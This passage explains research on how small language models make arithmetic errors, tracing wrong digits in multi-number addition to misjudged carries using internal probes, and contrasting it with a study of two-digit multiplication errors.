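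Nobody can observe directly which carry a model used, so Wen and colleagues worked backwards from the wrong digits of Qwen3-4B, which dates from 2025. One of their examples, with 12-digit numbers, is

651507672825 + 369229089834 + 294552136401 = 1315288899060

The model wrote the first six digits correctly and then a 9 instead of an 8. The digits in that column are 7, 9 and 2, which sum to 18, so an 8 requires a carry of 0 and a 9 requires a carry of 1. The model apparently added a carry that was not due. The columns to the right give a potential of 0.899, so the miss was fairly narrow. In general, a digit that is one too high or too low implies a carry that is off by one in the same direction. The researchers stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so earlier mistakes could not have caused the error.

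This reasoning works only if the model summed the column correctly. Wen and colleagues trained a probe to read that sum from the model's last layer. On an equal mix of correct and incorrect answers, the probe was right 89 percent of the time, far better than chance with 28 possible sums. In one set of 705 errors, 93 percent were off by exactly 1. Most of the errors therefore look like carry errors, but some probably came from adding the column incorrectly.

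They also tried to rebuild each answer digit from the column sum and the carry, using probes to read one or both from the model's internal activity:

| Column sum | Carry | Digits correct |
|---|---|---|
| Read by probe | Read by probe | 86.7% |
| Read by probe | Correct value | 96.0% |
| Correct value | Read by probe | 90.5% |

Supplying the correct carry helped much more than supplying the correct column sum, which fits the view that the carry is the weaker part of the calculation. A probe can miss information the model has, so some of the gap may also come from the carry being harder for the probe to read.

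The estimated noise rose from 0.05 when the model added three 10-digit numbers to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five. Wen and colleagues think that longer numbers also add noise. If so, the two explanations would be linked, because the same carry chain would be harder to resolve in a longer number. But their only comparison across lengths also changed the model. Qwen3-8B had about the same noise on 12-digit numbers as the smaller Qwen3-4B had on 10-digit ones.

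The account does not extend to multiplication, at least in small models. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, fitted the same noise model to two-digit multiplication by Qwen3.5-2B, a 2026 model, and it predicted the errors worse than a constant error rate. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 93 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent for random wrong digits. A digit with the correct parity is off by an even amount, so a single missed or extra carry of 1 can't explain the error.
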